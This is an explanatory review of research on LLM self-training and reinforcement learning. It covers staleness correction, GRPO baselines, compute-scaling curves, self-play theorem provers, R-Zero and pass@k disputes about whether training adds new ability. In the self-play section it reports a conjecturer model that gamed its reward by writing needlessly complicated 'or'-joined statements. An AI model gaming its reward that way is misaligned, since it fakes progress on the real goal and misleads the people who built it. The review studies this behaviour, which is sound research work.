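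Large training systems generate answers and train at the same time, so the answers they train on rarely come from the current version of the model. They correct for this by multiplying each answer's update by p(y)/p_old(y), the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. An answer that has become twice as likely then counts twice as much. Very large ratios would let a few answers dominate the training, so most methods cap them.

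In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tested how much the timing of model updates matters. In one setup, the machines writing answers received each new version of the model immediately, even in the middle of an answer. In the other, they finished a whole batch first. Immediate updating made training much more efficient because the machines spent less time idle, but both setups approached a similar final score. However, training ran only about eight updates ahead of the model writing the answers, while Zeng and colleagues made 500 updates in each round, so the result doesn't rule out that ordinary rounds level off at a lower score.

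### What failed attempts add

GRPO and similar methods weight each answer by its reward minus the average reward for that question. If four of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25. Before any rescaling, each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25, so training makes the wrong answers less likely.

With unlimited samples, subtracting the average reward would change nothing, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so Σ p ∇log p is zero. It helps by getting more out of a limited sample. Suppose a model has one right and one wrong answer to a question and gives each half the time. If it trains only on right answers, a right answer raises the log-odds of success by 0.5 units and a wrong one does nothing, for an average of 0.25. If the average reward of 0.5 is subtracted, every answer raises the log-odds by exactly 0.25, so the update has no sampling noise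 and wrong answers contribute as much to it as right ones.

In this example, the failures' share of the average update equals the success rate, so at a success rate of 90%, failures contribute 90% of the update. But because failures are rare at that point, each one produces a large change, which makes the updates noisier than they would be with right answers alone. Negative examples therefore help most on problems of medium difficulty.

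Subtracting the average also stops training on problems that the model always solves, since every weight is then zero. A method that uses only right answers would keep training on these problems and favor whichever wordings the model happened to write, which narrows its outputs. The weights are also zero when every attempt fails, so including failures in training doesn't help with problems that the model never solves.

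Training on failures is not always better in practice. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, tuning the learning rate for each. The best method trained only on correct proofs, and only for statements that the model proved in at most half of its attempts. A version of expert iteration that stopped sampling well-solved statements did almost as well. CISPO, which gives failures negative weight, did worst because its entropy collapsed. Both of the better methods excluded easy statements, which may have mattered more than whether they used failures.

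### How scores grow with computing power

If the plateau comes from the recipe, scores should keep rising when a better recipe gets more computing power. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (work on specialized AI chips) measuring this. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through them repeatedly. They then measured its average success on 1,000 more problems from the same collection and fitted this curve:

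R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R(C) is the score after using an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how quickly the score nears the ceiling. If B is 1, the model has made 33% of its total gain at half of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 67% at twice C_mid, 80% at four times C_mid and 89% at eight times C_mid.

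A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted its scores up to 100,000 hours, or 7,400 training steps. The ceiling for the team's best recipe, ScaleRL, was an average success rate of 61%. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

The ceiling varied with the recipe. The table shows the effects of changes to it. The team tested some of these changes (those to precision, loss function, solved problems and immediate updating) on earlier versions of the recipe, and the rest on the finished one.

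| Change | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the model's final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO) instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling |
| Dropping problems once the model solves them 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
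| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Immediate updating of the answer-writing model | Similar ceiling, reached faster |
| More answers per problem, with fewer problems per batch | Almost no change |

The effect of precision strongly supports the recipe view. The programs that write answers and the programs that train on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and these rounding differences distort the ratio that corrects for staleness. Numerical error accounted for nine points of what looked like a limit on learning. The batch-size result resembles what happened in ReST-EM. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while scores on problems like the training ones kept rising, and larger batches avoided this.

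In a second set of experiments, however, the team reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, and most versions approached nearly the same ceiling, differing mainly in speed. Even precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place. A flaw can therefore lower the ceiling of a weak recipe without lowering that of a strong one, and fixing flaws one after another eventually stops raising the ceiling.

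*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) suggests more generally that the data, the quality of the verifier, the model's architecture and the length allowed for answers can raise or lower the performance ceiling, while the loss function, sampling, precision and order of problems mainly affect how fast training reaches it. This division fits Khatri and colleagues' experiments on the finished recipe better than their earlier ones. If the division is right, better updates alone will not remove a plateau, but better problems or verifiers might.

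Fitting a curve of this kind cannot prove that a ceiling exists, because the formula assumes one. In the example with B equal to 1, the gains at half of C_mid, at C_mid and at twice C_mid are evenly spaced. If the run stopped there, a straight line against the logarithm of compute would fit just as well, and a straight line has no ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds from its own fits that only very long runs can identify the ceiling reliably. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive both the S-shaped curve and the straight line as approximations to the same learning process. In their tests, the fitted curves predicted later scores better for some training data and benchmarks than for others.

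The logarithmic scale also explains part of the slowdown in published loops. On a curve that rises by a fixed amount per doubling of compute, gains per round shrink even when no ceiling is near. Going from one round to three equal rounds is only about 1.6 doublings, while going from 1,500 GPU-hours to 100,000 is about six. Most self-training runs are therefore too short for researchers to tell a true ceiling from ordinary diminishing returns.

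A model's performance after reinforcement learning also depends on what it learned beforehand, which a self-training recipe cannot change. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, strongly predicted its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and less closely predicted its score before reinforcement learning.

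### Theorem provers that write their own statements

Even a perfect update rule needs problems that the model can sometimes solve. Several teams have therefore trained a model to write new problems as well as solve them. This kind of self-play rewards the problem-writer for problems that are hard but solvable, so the difficulty can rise as the solver improves.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, measured how few new correct proofs a model may find for a fixed set of statements. When their model had proved about 11% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, they sampled 2.5 million proofs of the rest, and only 131 were correct. Another round of expert iteration would therefore have had almost no new proofs to train on.

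The Self-play Theorem Prover uses the model as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer takes a statement that the model has already proved, along with a lemma from the proof, and writes a related conjecture. The prover attempts each conjecture 32 times, and a proof checker determines which attempts succeed. The conjecturer then trains on conjectures that the prover proved in at least one but no more than a quarter of its attempts. A filter removes conjectures that are long compared with their proofs, to discourage artificial complexity. The method also favors conjectures that resemble the statements still unproved.

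At least 47% of the conjectures were provable, so the prover had far more to learn from. Over 48 rounds in Lean, the model proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, while the best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.2%. That earlier result came from a different system, but Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration with the same number of samples, and self-play improved faster. They saw the same pattern over 58 rounds with Isabelle, another proof checker.

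The 28.5% includes every statement proved at any point, so it rises partly because the system makes repeated attempts. Better evidence of improved skill comes from miniF2F, a separate benchmark, where pass@128 rose from 50.4% for the starting model to 61.2%. The system also appeared to have provable statements left. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved LeanWorkbook statements by hand and judged seven to be provable and the rest faulty. From this they estimated that a perfect prover could prove between 39% and 69% of the collection.

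Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for 200 rounds and found a different cause of saturation. The conjecturer learned to exploit its reward by writing needlessly complicated statements. In one version of the system, over 80% of the conjecturer's statements eventually had conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion grew nearly ten times as long. The solver proved many of these statements, but this helped it less with the real targets.

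Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a guide, a copy of the starting model that scores each new statement for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer is also given an unsolved target problem and attempts to write an easier, related one. With the guide, the statements stayed similar in length and form to the originals. The full system passed the fitted ceiling of the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own ceiling was 7% higher.

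Most of that advantage remained when the guide was removed. The fitted ceiling fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, a difference only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fits. Showing the conjecturer a specific target mattered more than the guide did. A version with neither the target nor the guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, although it produced plenty of difficult statements. Another version kept the conjecturer fixed, and the solver soon mastered the kind of problem the conjecturer wrote.

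In the headline comparison of *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts per statement. But the smaller model's total includes every statement it solved in any attempt during training, and it made eight attempts at each one in every round, so the comparison does not show that it had become the better prover.

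The recipe also affected output diversity in this experiment. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, it soon solved each problem either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward for such problems, so it stopped learning, and self-play reached about the same ceiling as CISPO alone. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyzes when a prover and a conjecturer can expand the set of theorems they can prove.

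### Self-made problems outside theorem proving

Programming offers a similarly firm check. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes small programs with inputs and then solves three kinds of puzzles about them: predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits examples. Python runs the code to check both the tasks and the answers. The model's reward for writing a task is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it always or never succeeds.

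The models improved on standard tests even though the self-play used no human-written problems. The average score across programming and mathematics rose from 35.0% to 40.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 40.2% to 50.4% for the 7-billion model, and from 40.1% to 53.3% for the 14-billion model. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

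*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside check. A "Challenger" writes mathematics questions, and a "Solver" answers each one ten times. The majority answer becomes the label. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that agree with the majority, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on questions where the majority answer received three to seven of the ten votes. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, with 15 training steps for the Solver in each round.

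| R-Zero, average score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.77 | **27.39** | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.71 | 39.19 | **39.20** | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | **49.07** | 46.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.64 | 52.39 | 53.24 | **53.62** | – |

The usual early plateau appeared even though every round brought new questions, so new questions alone do not prevent it. All four models made most of their gain in the first round, and the three that ran for a fourth round all ended below their peaks. Larger models peaked later.

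The labels also became less accurate. Huang, Yu and colleagues compared the labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds with answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. The labels matched 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions had also become harder. The Solver from the first round scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. The reward makes the decline in label accuracy hard to avoid because it favors questions the Solver is unsure about, where a majority vote is least reliable. A member of the team acknowledged to VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for such systems.

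It is less clear that bad labels caused the eventual fall in scores. The team measured label accuracy on the 4B model, which was still improving slightly in the third round, when more than a third of its labels were wrong. The team did not report label accuracy for the fourth round, when the model's score dropped.

Other systems have the same weakness. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the estimated label accuracy of VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. In the paper's alternative, a model describes an image as a list of separate claims, and a visual checker tests each one. The model trains on the descriptions that score best. A program then turns the trained model's descriptions into questions and computes the answers.

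Labels can also improve over the rounds if the system gets outside help. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) gives the model a small set of easy problems with known answers before it labels harder ones itself. Over three rounds, the model's labels grew more accurate even as the selected problems became harder. With known answers for only 10% of the data, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning that had them for all of it.

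Some newer loops have not plateaued. *MM-Zero* (2026) trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters without outside data, and its accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds. Average accuracy was still rising in the fifth and final round. Five rounds is longer than R-Zero's gains lasted but far shorter than the theorem-proving runs.

| Loop | Check on answers | Length of run | How long gains lasted | Accuracy of self-made labels |
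|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and Ma | Lean or Isabelle | 48 or 58 rounds | Throughout | Not needed |
| Bailey and colleagues | Lean | 200 rounds | Throughout, with shrinking gains | Not needed |
| Zhao and colleagues | Python | Over 200 steps | Past 200 steps for the two larger models | Not needed |
| Huang, Yu and colleagues | Majority vote | Three or four rounds | One to three rounds | Fell from 79% to 63% |

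The loops with an outside verifier lasted much longer. They also differ in other ways, including the task and the amount of compute, so the table does not isolate the verifier's effect. But it is consistent with the direct comparisons of majority votes and true labels described earlier.

### Whether the remedies remove the plateau

Critics of the recipe view can accept these gains and still reply that the remedies mostly delay the plateau. The fitted ceiling is 61% for Khatri and colleagues' best recipe and 67% for Bailey and colleagues' self-play. Larger models in R-Zero peaked later but still peaked. Adjusting the temperature in B-STaR and reusing failed attempts in HSIR raised scores, but HSIR's gains had nearly vanished by the third round.

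The reply is strongest against claims that a model can improve indefinitely without outside help, because most successful remedies add outside information. Lean and Python correctly mark every attempt as right or wrong. Dong and Ma also drew on libraries of proofs and a large collection of problems, all written by people. Bailey and colleagues used one OpenAI model to remove impossible statements and another to write 2,048 examples for training the guide. They also revised the guide's instructions by hand after studying the flaws in a long test run.

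However, a proof checker, unlike a stock of human solutions, can check any number of new statements. If "learning from one's own outputs" includes checking them with a program, the long runs show that the usual stop after two or three rounds is not a general limit. If it means learning with no outside check, the evidence from R-Zero and the majority-vote runs favors the critics.

Better updates also do not prevent other abilities from getting worse. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B models with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not all of its other abilities.

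According to their theory, this happens because training strengthens the strategies that work on the training problems, and this preference spreads to other problems the model treats as similar. If one of those problems needs a strategy that training has made rare, the model does worse on it. Fresh samples and negative examples would not remove this effect, because it comes from the choice of training problems.

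### The larger loop of AI research

AI systems also help people do AI research, including the research that produces their successors. A plateau in self-training on fixed data does not show how much this research can improve AI systems, because self-training usually holds the problems, verifier, training code and model size constant, whereas research can change all of them. Each experiment also provides new information about what works, which a model does not get by training on its own judgements. The precision fix in Khatri and colleagues' experiments is a small example. More training under the old settings would not have produced it, but a researcher could find it, and an AI system doing research might. This does not show how quickly AI systems could find such improvements, or whether each would make the next one easier to find.

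Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the idea of rapid self-improvement, described it in 2008 as what happens when people give an AI the problem of redesigning its own thinking. Each improved version would be better at making the next. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the process would speed up in this way. He accepts that AI coding tools are making research much easier and expects at least a year of rapid progress. But he argues that explosive growth requires a loop that runs by itself, amplifies its own gains and loses no efficiency, and that friction undermines all three conditions. AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's test loss, while building a leading model means balancing many goals. Adding more agents and computing power also brings more repetition and waste. Lambert therefore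 expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

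## Whether the early gains were new ability

A model that scores higher after self-training may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may now reliably give answers that it used to find only occasionally. If training only helps a model choose among answers it could already produce, its single-attempt accuracy should rise toward its earlier pass@k and stop near there, which would explain the plateau. If training builds new skill, that limit doesn't apply, and something else must cause the plateau.

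### Four rounds on four sets of problems

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, examined this for training in rounds. They used three open models (Llama-2 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B) and four sets of problems: CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. They count five iterations, but only the last four are self-training, because the first is ordinary fine-tuning on the answers that come with each dataset. In each self-training round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to every training problem. The team compared fine-tuning on the correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and alternating between the two.

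Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five iterations. The table shows Mistral-7B's best accuracy from any iteration, using greedy decoding.

| Mistral-7B (%) | Before self-training | Correct answers only | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | **79.9** | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | **72.8** |
| MATH | 11.6 or 13.9 | 15.4 | 15.3 | **17.6** |
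| MBPP | 35.2 | 35.8 | **37.0** | 36.4 |

The paper gives two different starting scores for MATH. Taking the best of several test scores slightly exaggerates the gains, and the gains on MBPP are smaller than the standard error of about two points.

Wu, Li and Liu suggest using DPO or alternation if more than half of the starting model's sampled answers are correct, and fine-tuning on correct answers otherwise. In their own results, however, alternation did best for Mistral-7B on MATH, where only 14% of the sampled answers were correct.

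### Testing the newly solved problems

The team then tested whether the starting model could already solve the problems that Mistral-7B appeared to have learned. For each iteration, they took the test problems that the trained model solved with greedy decoding and the starting model did not, and sampled up to 64 answers to each from the starting model. As the number of samples grew, the share of problems with at least one correct answer came close to 100%. Wu, Li and Liu concluded that self-training adds hardly any new problem-solving ability and mainly makes the model better at selecting correct answers it could already give.

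This result means very little for CommonsenseQA, because 64 random guesses at a question with five options almost always include the right one. Lucky answers are rarer in mathematics and programming, but still possible, because the mathematics check covered only the final answer and each MBPP problem has only three tests.

The team's method of choosing newly solved problems also favors their conclusion. With greedy decoding, the starting model can fail a problem that it would solve in 40% of random samples. Training can easily turn these near misses into successes, and they probably make up much of the set. A problem whose success rate rose from one in a million to 20% would be better evidence of new ability, but the trained model would probably still fail it with greedy decoding, which would exclude it from the set.

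A model can also score high with 64 samples even if most of its attempts fail. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. The test therefore shows that the model could already sometimes solve most of the newly solved problems, but it doesn't rule out that the model learned something in going from occasional to regular success.

### Diversity and harder problems

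In the same experiments, both correct and incorrect answers became less diverse over the rounds. This was true on all three measures of diversity, each calculated from 50 answers per problem. The first, distinct n-grams, is the share of word sequences, from one to five words long, that are unique. The second is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of answers, calculated with Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The third is the share of distinct equations, which the B-STaR team also measured.

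Two of these measures, the share of equations that are distinct and the share of n-grams that are distinct, can fall even if the model's range of methods stays the same. Suppose a problem has two correct methods that use three equations each. Two correct answers, one by each method, contain six equations that are all different, so the equation score is 100%. Forty correct answers split between the same methods contain 120 equations but only six different ones, so the score is 5%. A model that becomes more accurate produces more correct answers per problem, which lowers the score unless researchers compare equal numbers of correct answers.

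The decline among incorrect answers is better evidence, because there are fewer incorrect answers as accuracy rises, and having fewer answers should raise the score. The Sentence-BERT measure averages over pairs, so the number of answers doesn't bias it in this way, but it may rate answers that use different methods as similar because they are about the same problem. Together, the three measures are stronger evidence of narrowing than any one alone.

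For the last test, Wu, Li and Liu trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on the algebra problems in MATH, which range from level 1 to level 5. Fine-tuning on correct answers and alternation both lowered overall accuracy on these problems, while DPO raised it. They also computed the gap between the easiest and hardest levels:

disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1

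All three methods widened this disparity. The researchers concluded that DPO improved on easier problems at the expense of harder ones, but a wider disparity alone doesn't show that performance on harder problems suffered. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on level 1 and from 5% to 6% on level 5, the disparity grows from 87.5% to 88% even though the model improved on both.

A larger model transferred better. When the team repeated the alternating method on GSM8K with Llama-2 70B, its accuracy on MATH improved over the rounds, but its outputs became less diverse and its GSM8K accuracy declined after the fourth round. The team suspects that transfer improves with model size, but the larger run also trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, so size was not the only difference.

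### The same dispute over reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has prompted a larger version of this argument. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared trained models with the base models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the share solved within 128 attempts per problem was about nine percentage points higher for a base model with 32 billion parameters than for its trained version.

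The base and trained models solved largely the same problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a different trained model solved one that its base model had missed but failed four that its base model had solved.

The size of the loss depends on how long training lasts. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results during GRPO training, measured on 821 held-out problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level math benchmark.

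| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought over 80% of the gain in pass@1 and barely changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The early training therefore barely narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, and did not visibly widen it. Base models commonly overtake trained models at large k, but not always by k = 256. Of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these problems, and all six slightly exceeded it on MATH problems.

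Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound reasoning for five of the base model's six problems (leaving out one unclear case) and four of the trained model's six.

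In distillation, a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. The pass@k curve of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model's, even at large k. This is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect a wider range of ability when a model acquires one.

The difference may be because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model writes. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods learned nothing on a synthetic graph problem that the base model never solved. All four succeeded when the base model started with a success rate of about 20%. A model can still learn to solve such problems if practice on easier ones carries over. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents training on a planned sequence of problems as a way to overcome this limit.

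### ProRL and thousands of attempts

The best-known case for new ability is ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning that Liu, Diao and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks, using several techniques to preserve exploration. They reported that it solved some problems that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts they tested.

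In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL models with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per problem on some tasks. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. For each problem, the team recorded whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither ever produced a correct answer.

| | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

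Chance could produce some of these changes, because a model that very rarely succeeds may get one correct answer in one test and none in the next. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses should be about equal. The loss was more than three times as large as the gain, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Results on individual tasks support both sides. On a hard version of graph coloring, in which neighboring points must have different colors, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every problem, so the gain was in reliability. On three other tasks, including a different graph-coloring task, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with the other model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with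 40%.

Differences in answer format may have inflated the original gap. The base model often wrote answers that the checker could not read, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. ProRL had trained on the same family of tasks and generally followed the expected format. Wu, Xuan and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more notations, and the gains in their comparison remain after these corrections.

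The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher than fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but with 256 attempts it reached 55.1%, compared with 66.9% for fine-tuning and 63.2% for the base model. Fine-tuning, like distillation, could draw on solutions that the model had not written.

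### Evidence that training adds something

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue, based on how training chooses its updates, that a fall in total pass@k can hide real gains. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, and its true success rate is also one in eight. It already has a nearly 100% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it may make rare solutions to other problems even rarer.

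They therefore followed the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly early on, while losses on other problems built up over time. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found a similar sequence. After 30 steps of a different run, their model had gained 13 problems on OlympiadBench and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained only five and lost 61. Early training may thus enable a model to solve some new problems, and later training may undo part of that gain.

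A problem that goes from no successes to one is weak evidence of learning. If the true success rate has not changed, a single success among two sets of 256 attempts is equally likely to fall in either set. With c successes in total, the chance that all of them fall in the later set is

C(256, c) / C(512, c),

which is 50% for one success, 3.1% for five and 0.09% for ten. Researchers who track hundreds of problems should expect some of the smaller changes by chance.

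Chen, Zheng and colleagues restricted training updates to problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on two benchmarks. Since every attempt on these problems was wrong, the training only made the model less likely to produce the sampled wrong answers, without giving it a correct solution to imitate. Their full method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30, from a single run.

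These experiments show that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model's range. They are less conclusive about whether it creates entirely new ability, because a model can fail a problem eight times and still be able to solve it. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts will still fail eight times in a row 87% of the time. Some of the improvement may come from the model more often finding solutions that it previously found only rarely.

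Studies of models' internal workings also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity, and scored their connection to reasoning. Training strengthened many features that the base model already had, but 13 others rose from near zero early in training to clearly positive scores by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training improved behavior by changing the distribution of outputs, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors changed little. The two results are compatible because the second concerns only arithmetic errors. New features are also only indirect evidence of new ability, since they do not show that the model can solve a problem it previously could not.

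### When a rare success counts as an ability

No finite number of failures can prove that a model lacks an ability. After 256 failures, a success rate of up to about 1.2% is still plausible at the 95% confidence level, and after 16,384 failures the limit is about 0.02%. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts and unrestricted sampling, even an untrained model would eventually write a correct solution by accident. "Can solve" therefore has to mean "solves more often than some chosen rate", and whether a model can solve a problem may depend on the rate chosen.

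The sampling settings matter too. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu, Xuan and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which draws each token only from the most probable ones that together make up 95% of the probability. This rules out some answers however many attempts the model makes, so a base model that fails under these settings might succeed under others.

Selection and new ability can also be stages of the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models reach new problems by improving skills they already have, because the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the model has an independent 80% chance of getting each step right. It completes the solution about once in 7,500 attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the rate to 99% per step, the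 model completes the solution 67% of the time. It can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice, without having learned any new kind of step.

A gain in reliability alone can still be very useful. At a success rate of 1%, a user needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. At 80%, two attempts are enough. The user also needs a way to recognize the correct answer, but many tasks have no easy check, and majority voting rarely helps a model that is right 1% of the time. Reliability also matters when one task depends on another. A model that succeeds 80% of the time completes five such tasks in a row about a third of the time, while a model that succeeds 1% of the time almost never does.

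The losses also matter in practice. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and search are most useful on problems that a model solves only occasionally. If training removes those rare solutions, the model becomes less useful for systems that search through many answers, even as its single-attempt score rises. The paper recommends treating three aims separately: keeping rare correct solutions, making known ones more reliable and finding new ones.

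### The ceiling and the plateau

If training mainly selects among answers the starting model can already produce, that model's pass@k should be a rough ceiling on accuracy, but accuracy usually plateaus far below it. In the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems was 28.3% after 450 steps, while the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. The run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues also levelled off at less than half of the base model's pass@256. Lucky guesses could explain the gap only if they made up a large share of those pass@256 scores, which the hand checks make unlikely.

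Even if every early gain came from better selection, the plateau needs another explanation, such as overfitting, because the models stopped improving while most of the possible gains from selection remained. Part of the reason is that better selection on training problems carried over only partly to other problems. Over the same 450 steps, accuracy in the GRPO run rose from 9.9% to 42.5% on the training problems, much more than on held-out ones.

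### What "self-improvement" can claim

Papers that report self-improvement usually base the claim on pass@1 or a win rate. These scores can show that a model has become more reliable at a task, which is a real improvement, but not that it has learned to solve harder problems. When Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, they suggested that their model had learned to do so. Testing that claim requires comparing the trained model with the starting model after both have made many attempts at the same problems.

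Some papers report part of this evidence. ReST-EM's pass@k rose, Polu and colleagues ran an untrained control, and Dong and Ma's prover improved at pass@128. All three results support wider ability better than a rising single-attempt score does, but each holds only for the number of attempts tested.

A model can solve the same number of problems after training as before, but not the same problems. In one comparison by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, a model solved 12 language problems before training and 12 after, but it had lost two of the original 12 and gained two others. Reporting gains and losses separately would let readers tell an unchanged model from one that had exchanged some abilities for others.
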